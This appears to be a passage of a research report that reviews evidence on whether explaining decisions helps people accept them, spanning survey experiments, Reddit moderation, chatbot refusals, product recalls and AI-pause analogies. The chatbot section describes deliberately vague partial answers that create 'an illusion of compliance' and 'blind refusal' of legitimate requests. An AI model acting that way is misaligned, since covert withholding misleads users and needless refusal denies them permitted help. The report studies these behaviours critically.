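### The euthanasia experiment

Everyone at Greenberg's two plants lost money, and most people in the Dutch study had no strong reason to oppose the decision. To test whether giving reasons helps people accept a decision they opposed, researchers need a question on which people already disagree. Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019), in *A matter of life or death*, used a proposal to legalise euthanasia that was before the Finnish parliament in December 2017.

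The researchers first asked 1,243 Finns for their own views on euthanasia. About 71 percent were in favour, 10 percent were against and the rest were neutral. Participants then read that a group of experts, ordinary citizens or members of parliament had discussed the issue and recommended either allowing it or not allowing it. About half also read an argument supporting the recommendation. The argument for euthanasia was that nobody with an incurable illness and intolerable pain should have to endure it against their will. The argument against was that euthanasia is a slippery slope that weakens respect for human life.

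Getting the recommendation they preferred raised people's approval of the process, their belief in its legitimacy and their confidence in political decision-making by roughly 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The argument had no overall effect on these three measures or on support for legalisation. But on two of the four measures, it changed the difference between people who got the recommendation they preferred and people who didn't. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the argument may have backfired by making disappointed people angrier.

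Their own figures give a more complicated picture. These are the scores for approval of the process, averaged over the three kinds of decision-maker:

| Participants | Without an argument | With an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Got the recommendation they wanted | 71 | 77 |
| Had no preference | 63 | 58 |
| Got the opposite recommendation | 60 | 58 |

The gap in approval between winners and losers grew from 11 points to 19. Three quarters of that growth came from the winners, who liked the process better when somebody stated their own opinion back to them. The losers' approval fell by only 2 points. People with no preference reacted worse than the losers did, which is hard to explain as anger at an unwelcome conclusion. They may have thought less of people who offered a one-sided argument on a difficult moral question.

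The gap also widened on one other measure, support for legalising euthanasia. Among participants who got the opposite of what they wanted, support fell from about 78 to 73 when there was an argument. Most of these participants were supporters whom the group had told no, since far more participants favoured legalisation than opposed it. Reading the argument against legalisation seems to have persuaded them slightly, whereas a backlash should have increased their support.

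The experiment is therefore better evidence that stock arguments fail to console losers than that they enrage them. Christensen and colleagues deliberately chose arguments that every Finn would have heard before, and they advise decision-makers to answer people's specific concerns instead of making general statements. For a developer, "we take safety seriously" would be such a general statement.

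Who made the recommendation had a clearer effect than the argument for it. Participants rated a process as more legitimate when it involved experts than when it involved only politicians. But an argument from experts did not work noticeably better than the same argument from anyone else.

In Finland, reasons helped most with people who were already content, which conflicts with the workplace findings. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found across 45 independent samples that fair procedures usually matter most when the outcome is bad, and Shaw and his co-authors report the same for explanations.

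### Judges who sound fair

Judicial opinions are a severe test of whether explaining a decision makes people accept it, because a court has to publish its reasons even when much of the country will dislike them. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, ran two survey experiments in the United States, with 861 and 1,785 participants. The first group watched a real video of a police chase that ended when an officer ran a driver off the road. The second watched an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. Participants then read a newspaper-style report of a court ruling, with an extract from the judge's opinion.

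Robinson and Evans varied who won and how the judge wrote the decision. The fair-sounding judge called the case difficult, said the loser had a good point, admitted that the winner had exaggerated and mentioned deliberating for a long time. The one-sided judge wrote that the answer was obvious and that anyone would see the facts the same way.

In the first experiment, people who liked the outcome gave fairness ratings about 20 percent higher, while the fair-sounding opinion raised ratings by about 5 percent. In the second, agreement with the outcome had ten times the effect of the opinion's style. The style had no significant effect on the perceived legitimacy of the courts in either experiment. The researchers measured legitimacy with questions such as whether courts should have less power.

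These results support the view that outcomes matter most, but they test only how a decision is explained, because every participant read some reasons. Robinson and Evans did not include a ruling without reasons because it would have been much shorter than the others and perhaps less persuasive, which could have distorted the comparison. Many participants also overlooked the difference in style, and an even-handed tone they didn't notice could not have persuaded them. In the first experiment, participants were right only about two thirds of the time when asked questions such as whether the judge had found the case difficult.

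Disagreement with a ruling may also affect behaviour. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler, cited by Robinson and Evans, people who read about a trial whose outcome offended their moral commitments were more likely to be angry, call the result unfair and steal the pen they had borrowed. Greenberg's workers stole from the employer who had cut their pay, but the people in this experiment had no such connection with the court.

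### Reasons for one person's case

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, come closest to separating the content of a reason from the mere fact of giving one. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's programme. Some participants read that a person had decided and others that an automated system had. Each participant got one of five kinds of explanation:

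- no reason
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for such decisions
- the criteria, plus what in this case had led to the result
- the criteria, plus what would have had to be different for another result

The last two explanations raised perceived fairness compared with both no reason and the more abstract explanations. They raised it more for automated decisions than for human ones. Participants generally considered automated decisions less fair, but reasons that were specific enough to the individual closed most of that gap.

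The daycare case shows the difference between the last two kinds. The mother might learn that her daughter did not get a place because they live too far away, or that she would have got one if they lived a kilometre closer. The second form resembles an ending condition, because it states what would have to change. A company can include a similar condition when it restricts a model. "We have limited answers about this class of software flaw until the software's makers have repaired it" applies the rule to the case, and lets a user see whether the restriction should still be in force. By contrast, "This request breaks our usage policy" is close to the statement about applicable regulations.

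Henning and Langenbach measured perceived fairness, so their experiment does not show whether individual reasons would make anyone comply. It also concerns decisions about one person, whereas a pause affects everybody at once. A developer can still give reasons specific to the model and the failure, but not to each customer's loss.

### Why workplace and political studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of reason given. An employee who suspects that the company cut her pay out of greed is mistaken about a fact, and the company can correct her with a chart of lost contracts. A Finn who supports euthanasia has already heard the slippery slope argument many times and rejected it. The most effective workplace reasons are excuses, or claims that nothing else was possible, while political reasons are mostly justifications, which rely on people sharing a value.

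The amount of explanation also differs greatly between the studies. Greenberg compared a 90-minute meeting with a 15-minute one, while Christensen and colleagues added two sentences to a short text. It would have been surprising if two sentences had kept anyone from resenting a life-and-death decision.

Studies also differ in what they compare the reasons with. Workplace studies often take the bad outcome as fixed and measure what an explanation adds. Political studies usually vary the outcome too, which makes the effect of reasons look small by comparison. Greenberg's study allows a rough comparison with them because it included a plant without a pay cut. In his study, the difference between a good and a bad explanation was about 60 percent as large as the difference between a badly explained cut and no cut. In the two American court experiments, the corresponding figures are about 25 and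 10 percent. The outcome mattered more in all three, but an employer seems to gain much more by explaining a loss well than a judge does by writing politely.

Reactions to an AI pause could resemble either case. The owner of a small firm who needs the model for a client is more like the worker with the pay cut, because the reason for the pause is a fact about a failed test and she has an ongoing relationship with the company that failed to deliver. Someone who believes on principle that AI companies should slow down, or that nobody should be able to stop them, is more like a Finn with a settled opinion on euthanasia. The same announcement might calm the owner without changing that person's view. If AI becomes a more partisan subject, more people will have settled opinions about it.

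### What a vignette leaves out

The experiments on public decisions used vignettes, so the restrictions did not affect participants. In the Dutch study, a participant who read that a regulator had fined a school did not have to find her child another school. Participants also could not circumvent the restrictions, so these experiments cannot test whether giving reasons reduces circumvention. Greenberg's theft figures are the best evidence on that question in this group of studies.

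Participants also see the full explanation, while most real customers would see less of it, perhaps only a headline. Nobody in the experiment contradicts the official reasons, whereas in real life a rival, a journalist or an angry user is likely to do so within hours. A vignette also takes only minutes, so it cannot show how people react months later if the company's stated reason turns out to be false, or if the promised condition for restoring the feature is met and the feature stays off.

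Most of these omissions suggest that vignettes make explanations look more useful than they are, but there is some evidence in the other direction. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 samples with 3,481 participants from experiments on explaining selection procedures to job applicants. Explanations improved applicants' views of the employer and of the procedure's fairness, and the effect on fairness was larger in real hiring than in the laboratory. People who want the job have more reason to care why they must take a personality test. Customers who depend most on a withdrawn model may likewise read and check its maker's reasons more carefully than survey participants would.

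## Evidence from online moderation and chatbot refusals

Unlike participants in the vignette experiments, social media users lose something when a moderator deletes their post, and the site's records show whether they return and whether they break the rules again. These records cover millions of people, far more than a vignette experiment could. But the explanations were not randomly assigned, so it is hard to tell what effect they had.

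Most of the research concerns Reddit, a discussion site with more than a million communities called subreddits. Volunteers moderate each one under its own rules, and they remove about a fifth of all posts. Reddit doesn't automatically tell the author that a post has been removed, and the author can still see it on their own profile. Moderators can therefore say nothing, tell the author about the removal, or also explain why they did it. An AI developer that restricts a model has similar options.

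### Explanations and later removals

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the explanations for post removals with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, and found that many taught users about the community's norms. In their regressions, users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

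A smaller study had similar results. According to the UF Warrington College of Business, Liangfei Qiu and a co-author examined more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 Reddit users. Users whose posts moderators had removed went on to break fewer rules and write better-received posts, and both links were stronger when users received explanations. Qiu says that bans, unlike removals, shut people out altogether and often make them resentful and defiant. By that reasoning, a capability restriction should provoke less defiance than a withdrawal, because customers can keep using the model for other things.

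### What people thought of losing a post

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed users within hours of a removal. Their software picked recent posts at random, waited three hours to give moderators time to act, and messaged users whose posts had disappeared. About 8 percent of these users completed the survey, which left 907 usable responses.

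Of the respondents, 24 percent agreed that the removal was fair and 60 percent disagreed. In their written comments, 37 percent said they did not understand why their post had been removed. Another finding was that 42 percent had not known about the removal until they received the researchers' invitation.

The researchers used regressions to see which experiences were linked to a judgement of fairness and which to an intention to post in the same subreddit again. In the table, 0 means no link, and a negative number means the response was less likely among people who had the experience. The figures come from separate regressions, so they are only roughly comparable.

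| What the user reported | Judged the removal fair | Intended to post again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Suspected beforehand that moderators would remove the post | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Noticed the removal before the survey | 0.27 | No clear link |
| Found the rules clear | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Spent longer writing the post | -0.12 | -0.14 |
| Read the rules before posting | -0.31 | No clear link |

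Explanations were much more closely linked to perceived fairness than to the intention to return. If an AI company explains a restriction, its customers might similarly concede that it was fair but still leave.

Part of the fairness result may come from being told about the removal at all, though, rather than from being given a reason. Of the 907 people, 547 said they received no explanation, and many of them were probably among the 379 who had just learned from a stranger's message that their post was gone. The survey therefore cannot show how much a reason adds for somebody who already knows about the decision, which the Dutch study of regulators was meant to measure.

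The paper reports the result in the last row of the table inconsistently. Jhaver and colleagues state in their abstract that people who read the guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair, but their regression shows they were less likely to, a result they call surprising. They suggest that some rules are subjective or hard to follow, and some participants complained that their posts were removed even though they had followed the rules. If the regression is right, publishing rules in advance can make a decision harder to accept, because people can see when it doesn't seem to fit the rules.

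### What they wanted to hear

Among the 360 people who received an explanation, 64 percent said they learned something new from it, and those people were more likely to judge the removal fair. Explanations from humans and bots had no detectably different effect, and neither did public comments, private messages and short tags on the post. The researchers, who had moderated subreddits themselves, note that human moderators often paste in prepared text, so their messages can look identical to a bot's. The result doesn't show that a personal reply has no effect.

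The written comments show more clearly what was missing. Many people had seen similar posts stay up and wanted to know why moderators had singled out theirs. Others had checked the rules carefully and could not work out which one they had broken. One participant had spent half an hour on a post and was "quite furious". Another, who is autistic, wrote that she puts significant effort into communicating in a way other people will receive well, and that the effort had been for nothing. Only 3 percent of the comments mentioned a better understanding of how to post successfully.

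*Defaulting to Boilerplate Answers, they Didn't Engage in a Genuine Conversation* (Ma and Kou, 2023) takes its title from a complaint by YouTube creators about moderation. A notice such as "This post violates our community guidelines" gives a reason without specifying which guideline the post broke or how.

### People who only watched

Moderators on Reddit often explain a removal in a public comment at the top of the discussion. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied how these explanations affect others in the discussion, using 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science. They found 636 explanations from June 2022 and counted everyone who had commented in those discussions as a bystander, except the users whose posts were removed. They matched the bystanders with similar users who had not commented in any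 such discussion and compared the two groups' activity over the next six months.

Bystanders posted more than the matched users and interacted more with other people, so seeing an explained removal doesn't seem to discourage them from posting. The quality of their posts did not significantly improve.

Even the increase in posting is hard to attribute to the explanations. The researchers had no record of what each person read, and some bystanders may have commented and left before the moderator's message appeared. The comparison group had also seen no explained removals. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have needed to compare bystanders to explained removals with bystanders to unexplained ones.

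Public explanations can also shame the person they concern. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the 32-million-post study among people who run forums on the software Discourse, one moderator warned that people hate public shaming even more than they hate moderation. Another participant concluded that moderators should explain removals privately. A developer that blocks particular accounts faces a similar problem, since the explanation most useful to everyone else would expose the customer. If the developer instead pauses a model for everybody, it can publish its reasons without shaming any customer.

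### Who explains, and how

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared different explanations using data on 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from January 2021 to December 2025. Every event came with an explanation, so the study cannot show what happens when moderators give no explanation.

The researchers estimated each user's probability of self-censorship and of resistance. "Self-censorship" meant that the user's posting fell steeply enough to rank in the steepest 5 percent of changes among Reddit users. "Resistance" meant that moderators kept removing an unusually large share of the user's posts. The compliance score was the probability that a user did neither. A user with a 10 percent chance of self-censorship and a 5 percent chance of resistance would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

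Users complied most after a message from a bot. Their average compliance score was 0.045 higher than after a message from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a "modteam" account, which a subreddit's moderators share. They were also least likely to become inactive after a bot's message. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule without judging them. They suggest that a shared account, by contrast, is neither clearly human nor clearly automated and makes an appeal feel impossible.

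Another possible explanation for the bots' advantage is that they handle easier cases. More than half of their messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new to post, compared with about a sixth of the messages from other moderators. A newcomer can comply with that rule by waiting. The advantage persisted within each type of violation, and it was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. But bots probably catch the more obvious cases within each type and leave the more debatable ones to humans.

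What the user had done also made a difference. Compliance averaged 0.878 after formatting mistakes and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content.

Zhou and colleagues found that moderation messages explaining causes were associated with less resistance, but longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as strong for harmful content as for account problems. Messages with many logical connectives were associated with less resistance after a formatting mistake and more after an account problem. They conclude that reasoned explanations help only when the user has broken a clear rule and can correct the mistake. A user can fix a wrongly formatted title, but one whose account is too new can only wait, and nearly all customers of a paused model are in the same position.

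These wording results are fragile. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Most users showed almost no resistance. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since moderators may write the most to users they expect to argue.

### Did the explanations cause the improvement?

Comparing users who received an explanation with users who didn't can make explanations look effective even if they do nothing, because moderators choose whom to explain the rules to. A moderator will probably explain them to a newcomer who made an honest mistake but not to a spammer, and the newcomer was more likely to follow the rules next time even without an explanation.

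Explaining moderation decisions takes work, and in Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect so much of volunteers. The subreddits that manage it may also have clearer rules and more patient moderators, and either could improve behaviour. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, and the data do not include moderators' patience.

Users who leave also make the results harder to interpret. Someone who is too angry to return cannot break another rule, so depending on the analysis she is either dropped from the sample or counted as reformed. Zhou and colleagues partly deal with this by scoring steep falls in posting separately, but they cannot see whether these users now post the same material on another site. Earlier studies they cite found that bans and quarantines of whole communities often displaced harmful behaviour instead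 of ending it. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that users who stay after an explanation may have accepted the norm or just found a way around it. A user who starts misspelling a word after learning that a filter blocks it would look like a success.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debates, where some users stayed active between breaking a rule and having their comment deleted. The researchers compared these users' behaviour before and after the deletion, which let them separate the effect of the deletion from that of having broken a rule. Deletion reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but the method does not show whether explaining a removal has any effect.

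A 2021 study by Tom Tyler and colleagues, as described by Jhaver and colleagues, found that users who were taught a platform's rules in the week after a removal were less likely to post new violating content. Several data sets point in the same direction, so explanations probably do some good, but the data are much less useful for estimating how much.

### How chatbots refuse

Chatbots are easier to experiment on because researchers can word the same refusal in several ways and control which version each person sees. Many users encounter capability restrictions through refusals.

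Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that users often considered brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than responses that gave information or redirected them, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models decline requests.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant made two requests to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings. The researchers worded the requests neutrally and gave participants either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to use offensively. Participants then saw one of five kinds of prepared response and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

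| Response | What the chatbot does | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives everything the user asked for | Best |
| Partial answer | Gives general information without usable details, and does not mention refusing | Less than half the damage to positive ratings that a bare refusal did |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives the reason | Between a partial answer and a bare refusal, and slightly better than redirection, especially for transparency |
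| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information | Between a partial answer and a bare refusal |
| Bare refusal | "I can't answer that." | Worst |

Giving users a reason for the refusal helped slightly more than pointing them elsewhere, but giving them part of an answer helped more than either. This fits the view that outcomes matter most, because a partial answer gives users some of what they asked for, whereas a reason only explains the refusal.

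The partial answer has a serious drawback, though, because it is deliberately vague and, as Zheng and colleagues write, creates "an illusion of compliance". Participants rated each answer immediately, so the experiment does not show how they would have felt if they had learned that the chatbot was deliberately withholding information. The anger over the hidden Fable 5 restriction suggests that many would have felt cheated. The experiment also did not test a partial answer that openly says what it leaves out and why, so it does not show whether this openness would remove the partial answer's advantage.

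Participants' approval is also a poor guide to whether a restriction is justified. They preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. Their ratings depended most on whether the response matched what they expected, and their opinion of what the chatbot should do partly followed what it had just done. If real users respond the same way, they may find a restriction more acceptable as they get used to it, whether or not there is a good reason for it.

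The participants were playing roles, however, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they kept to them. Each exchange also ended after one response, whereas a real user might argue, reword the request or open a rival's chatbot. The only measure of what users would do next was how willing participants said they were to use the chatbot again, so the experiment provides no evidence about circumvention.

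Research from 2026 looks beyond single replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites work by Tang and colleagues on mental health support, where a refusal can affect the user's relationship with the chatbot over time. It also cites work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", a model's tendency to decline any request to get round a rule, even if the rule is unjust or absurd. Suppose a tenant asks how to avoid a landlord's rule against receiving letters, and the chatbot replies that it cannot help people break rules. The tenant would be right to reject this reason, even though the chatbot stated it honestly and clearly.

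### From a deleted post to a withdrawn model

A refused request is often a capability restriction, so the refusal experiments apply fairly directly to restrictions. They apply less directly to withdrawals, because no chatbot remains to offer a partial answer. Keeping an older or weaker model running would be the nearest equivalent, and the experiments give some reason to expect that customers would prefer this to a good explanation.

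Deleting a post is less like withdrawing a model. A moderator's explanation tells people what they did wrong, and the improvement on Reddit may come mostly from people who learn a rule and then follow it. When a company withdraws a model because it failed a safety test, its customers have done nothing wrong, so an explanation cannot work by teaching them a rule. It can still change their opinion of the company or warn them off a dangerous substitute.

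The size of the loss also differs. In the 2019 survey, 31 percent of people had spent less than a minute on the post they lost, and 8 percent had spent more than ten minutes. Those who had spent longer were less likely to consider the removal fair. A firm that has spent six months building a product on a model has far more to lose than the people surveyed, so its owner will probably be harder to persuade.

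## Product recalls and vaccine pauses

A product recall resembles the withdrawal of an AI model more closely than a deleted post does, but most recalls work only if the owners act. A manufacturer cannot disable faulty tumble dryers in people's homes, so it has to persuade thousands of owners to stop using them, find the serial number and make a phone call. Lawmakers have therefore written detailed rules about what the company must tell owners.

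### What recall law makes companies explain

In the US, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) lists what the report must contain. The first version can be short, but it has to identify the maker and the affected vehicles, describe the defect and the risk, and explain how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones that the company is not recalling.

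The company submits the rest as it confirms it, including the number of vehicles, the estimated percentage with the defect, the plan for a free repair, and a chronology of the events that led to the decision. The chronology summarises warranty claims and field reports and gives the dates the company received them, so an official can see whether the company acted at once or ignored the problem for a year. If the company later finds that it miscounted the vehicles or needs a different repair, it has another five working days to correct the report.

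Owners get a simpler letter, which must have the words "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" at the top (NHTSA, 2022). The letter generally may not state or imply that there is no defect, or that the owner's vehicle doesn't have it, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Disclaimers* (2025).

The European Union (2026) goes further in Article 36 of its General Product Safety Regulation, which requires written recall notices for consumer products to describe the hazard clearly and avoid anything that could make it seem smaller. The article's examples of what to avoid are "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary", "in rare situations", "in specific situations" and any statement that nobody has reported an accident. In its template for these notices, the European Commission puts the hazard under the heading "Why is this product dangerous?"

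| Layer of the explanation | US vehicle report, sent to the regulator | EU recall notice, sent to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Which vehicles, how many, and how they differ from similar ones | Name, picture and identification numbers of the product |
| Reasons | The defect and the risk it creates | The hazard, without softening words |
| Supporting evidence | Dated chronology of claims and reports, or test results if the vehicle breaks a safety standard | None required |
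| What happens next | Repair plan and dates for contacting owners | What to do, and the choice of remedy |

Under Article 37 of the European rules, the company must also normally give consumers a choice between at least two remedies (repair, replacement or refund) at no cost to them.

Article 36 keeps some true statements out of the notice. If a heater has failed only twice in a million sales and hurt nobody, knowing this would help an owner decide how worried to be. The notice can't include it, because the purpose of the explanation is to make people stop using the heater. This fits poorly with Vredenburgh's idea that explanations should help people look after their own interests. One defence of the rule is that a company has an obvious motive to stress how rare its failures are.

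The procedure for American consumer products is different and gives companies some control over timing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has to let a company comment on the accuracy of information about a hazard before publishing it, according to GAO's audit of the agency, *Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Officials and outsiders told the auditors that this can delay agreement on the wording of a recall. If a company refuses to cooperate, the CPSC can issue a warning on its own, but it normally has to give the company at least 15 days to comment on that too. One commissioner worried that the agency could use these warnings to embarrass companies during negotiations.

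### How many people respond

Response rates depend heavily on the product. The vehicle figures below come from NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) and cover recalls from 2018 to 2022, grouped by the age of the oldest vehicle involved. The consumer product figures come from the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), in which an official presented data from 865 closed cases.

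| Recalled in the US | Share repaired, replaced or refunded |
|---|---|
| Vehicles up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Vehicles 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Vehicles 10 or more years old | 34% |
| Consumer products already in people's hands | About 6% |
| The same, priced under $20 | 4% |
| The same, priced at $10,000 or more | About 32% |

The CPSC's overall rate was much higher, at about 65 percent, because it includes stock still held by manufacturers and shops, which they can withdraw without persuading consumers.

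The figure of 6 percent makes consumers look more careless than they are, because it leaves out people who threw the product away and people who heard the warning and became more careful. In a European Commission survey of ten EU countries, 50 percent of people who had owned a recalled product said they had contacted the company, 13 percent had disposed of the product, 24 percent had kept using it with extra care, and 13 percent had done nothing. Those who did nothing most often said that the product was cheap, that they saw no risk in using it, or that the process took too much time or effort.

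For cars, how soon a repair is available seems to matter too. NHTSA found that owners had about 67 percent of vehicles repaired when companies had a repair ready within 60 days of reporting the defect, but about 45 percent when owners had to wait more than a year. Explaining a defect long before the repair is available gives owners a reason to worry before they can do anything about it.

### What the wording of a notice changes

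In a British survey, Electrical Safety First's *Consumer voices on product recall* (2014), 77 percent said they would be more likely to act on a recall if they knew the danger of not acting. But people are poor at predicting how they will respond to a recall. When the European Commission's researchers asked people to imagine one, 85 percent said they would contact the company, compared with the 50 percent who had done so in a real recall.

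In a study for BEIS, then the British government's business department, 3,024 people each saw one of four recall notices about a fictional washer-dryer that might overheat and catch fire (*Insights into product recall effectiveness*, 2020). One notice was plain, and the other three each added either a picture of the danger, a list of steps to take, or a sentence saying that the reader was probably affected. The four groups were about equally willing to respond, but people who saw the list of steps expected to respond sooner, and people who saw the picture were more distressed.

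A second test compared two short extracts about an electric heater, with and without the word "voluntary". People who saw the word thought it less dangerous to keep using the heater, but by well under a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and the word did not change whether they thought they had to act. This is weak support for Article 36, although a tiny change in perceived danger could matter across millions of notices. All four full notices mentioned the fire risk, so the experiment did not test whether giving the reason works better than leaving it out.

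Evidence from real recalls is mixed. The largest vehicle recall in US history involved Takata airbags, which could explode and fire metal fragments at people in the car. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), many owners who received recall letters misunderstood the danger. Some thought the airbag might just fail to inflate, and others thought a seatbelt would keep them safe. The recall's independent monitor found that words such as "kill" and "explode" did more to make owners act than "defective" or "faulty".

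NHTSA's statistical study of 3,297 recalls gives less reason to think that strong words raise repair rates. Its analysts considered 13 possible predictors of the repair rate, including whether the official description of the risk contained "death", "fire" or "injury". The three that mattered most were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the delay before a repair was available. The study used risk descriptions from recall records, so it did not directly test the letters that owners read. The words are also a crude sign of severity, because even the risk description for an incorrect tyre-pressure label can mention a crash.

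The sender of a recall notice may matter more than its wording. Some owners of cars with Takata airbags took the manufacturer's letters for scams or sales pitches. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as manufacturers' letters alone, and in one trial a letter sent jointly with an insurer produced a rate 350 percent higher than the manufacturer's usual messages. NHTSA attributes much of this to trust, but the state departments and the insurer also had better addresses. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its letters at all, in which case the wording made no difference. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), a summary by CPSC staff, likewise says recalls with direct notice to buyers are the most effective.

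Compulsion can get recalled cars repaired when letters to owners do not. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and 99.9 percent of the affected vehicles were eventually repaired or otherwise accounted for.

Companies also have a financial reason to soften an explanation. The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021) found that most EU notices at the time used language that could play down the risk. The Commission cites research on American carmakers in which the first company in a cluster of recalls suffered a stock market penalty up to 67 percent larger than the companies that followed. It also cites research in which investors took a prompt, voluntary recall as a sign that the defect was especially serious. An AI company that pauses a model before its rivals do might expect a similar reaction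 from investors.

Customers may be more forgiving than investors. After the Commission's recall experiment, 68 percent of the people who clicked on the notice called the manufacturer trustworthy or very trustworthy. However, people who already distrusted the company may not have clicked.

### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone on 19 August 2016. Two weeks later, after 35 reported failures worldwide, it stopped sales and offered to replace every phone, blaming a problem with the battery cells. In the US it started the exchange without the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), whose chairman later criticised companies that try to run a recall alone.

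The official American recall followed on 15 September and covered about a million phones. By then Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating batteries, including 26 of burns. The chairman gave a more specific reason than Samsung had, saying the battery was slightly too big for its compartment.

Samsung treated the fault as a defect in one supplier's batteries, so it sent out replacement phones with batteries from another supplier. In early October some of the replacements overheated too. One began smoking on a Southwest Airlines plane in Louisville, Kentucky, and the crew evacuated the passengers before take-off. Samsung ended production on 11 October, and two days later a second recall brought the American total to about 1.9 million phones, including replacements.

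Samsung gave its full account in January 2017. It described tests on 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, and three outside engineering firms presented or contributed their own analyses. The two types of battery had different faults. In the first, the casing left too little room and bent a corner of the electrodes. In the second, rough welds could pierce the insulation and cause a short circuit, and some cells lacked a piece of insulating tape.

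The September explanation was therefore partly right about the first battery. Samsung's serious mistake was to promise that a replacement would be safe. A customer who believed Samsung, returned one dangerous phone and received another had more reason to be angry than one who ignored the recall. Samsung could have said that it had not yet reproduced the failure, and offered only refunds until it had. It would have lost sales, but it would not have ruled out a second cause.

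Owners nevertheless returned about 96 percent of the roughly three million phones sold, a far higher rate than for most consumer products. The January account cannot have caused this, because most owners had returned their phones before Samsung published it. They had other reasons to do so, since the phone was expensive and fully refundable, the fires were on the news, and the US government had banned the model from aircraft. In December 2016 Samsung also announced a software update that would stop the remaining American phones from charging. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to distribute it, because it could leave a customer without a working phone in an emergency.

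### The Cruise robotaxi suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's early statements to the press described the human driver's part and the taxi's braking but left out the dragging. The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued the company's permits. The department later said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video.

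On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It published its reasons, which included that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It set no end date for the suspension and said it had told Cruise what steps to take. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

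Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud because they had planned to rely on the video. The firm did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive the regulators, though it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the finding about intent may warrant some caution.

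Whatever the motive, the omission gave regulators a second ground for suspending Cruise's permits. Engineers could correct what the car did after a collision, but that would not settle officials' doubts about what Cruise would tell them next time. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. A full account on 3 October might not have saved the permits, because the department also judged the cars unsafe, but it would have removed the second ground for suspension.

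The meetings also show that evidence can be inadequate without an explanation of why it matters. An official who watched the whole video might still have missed its importance if nobody pointed out that the car had moved again with a person beneath it.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

The US pause of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021 is the clearest case of a temporary halt that officials explained immediately and in detail. On 13 April the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine. Their joint statement said that six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare type of blood clot in the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses.

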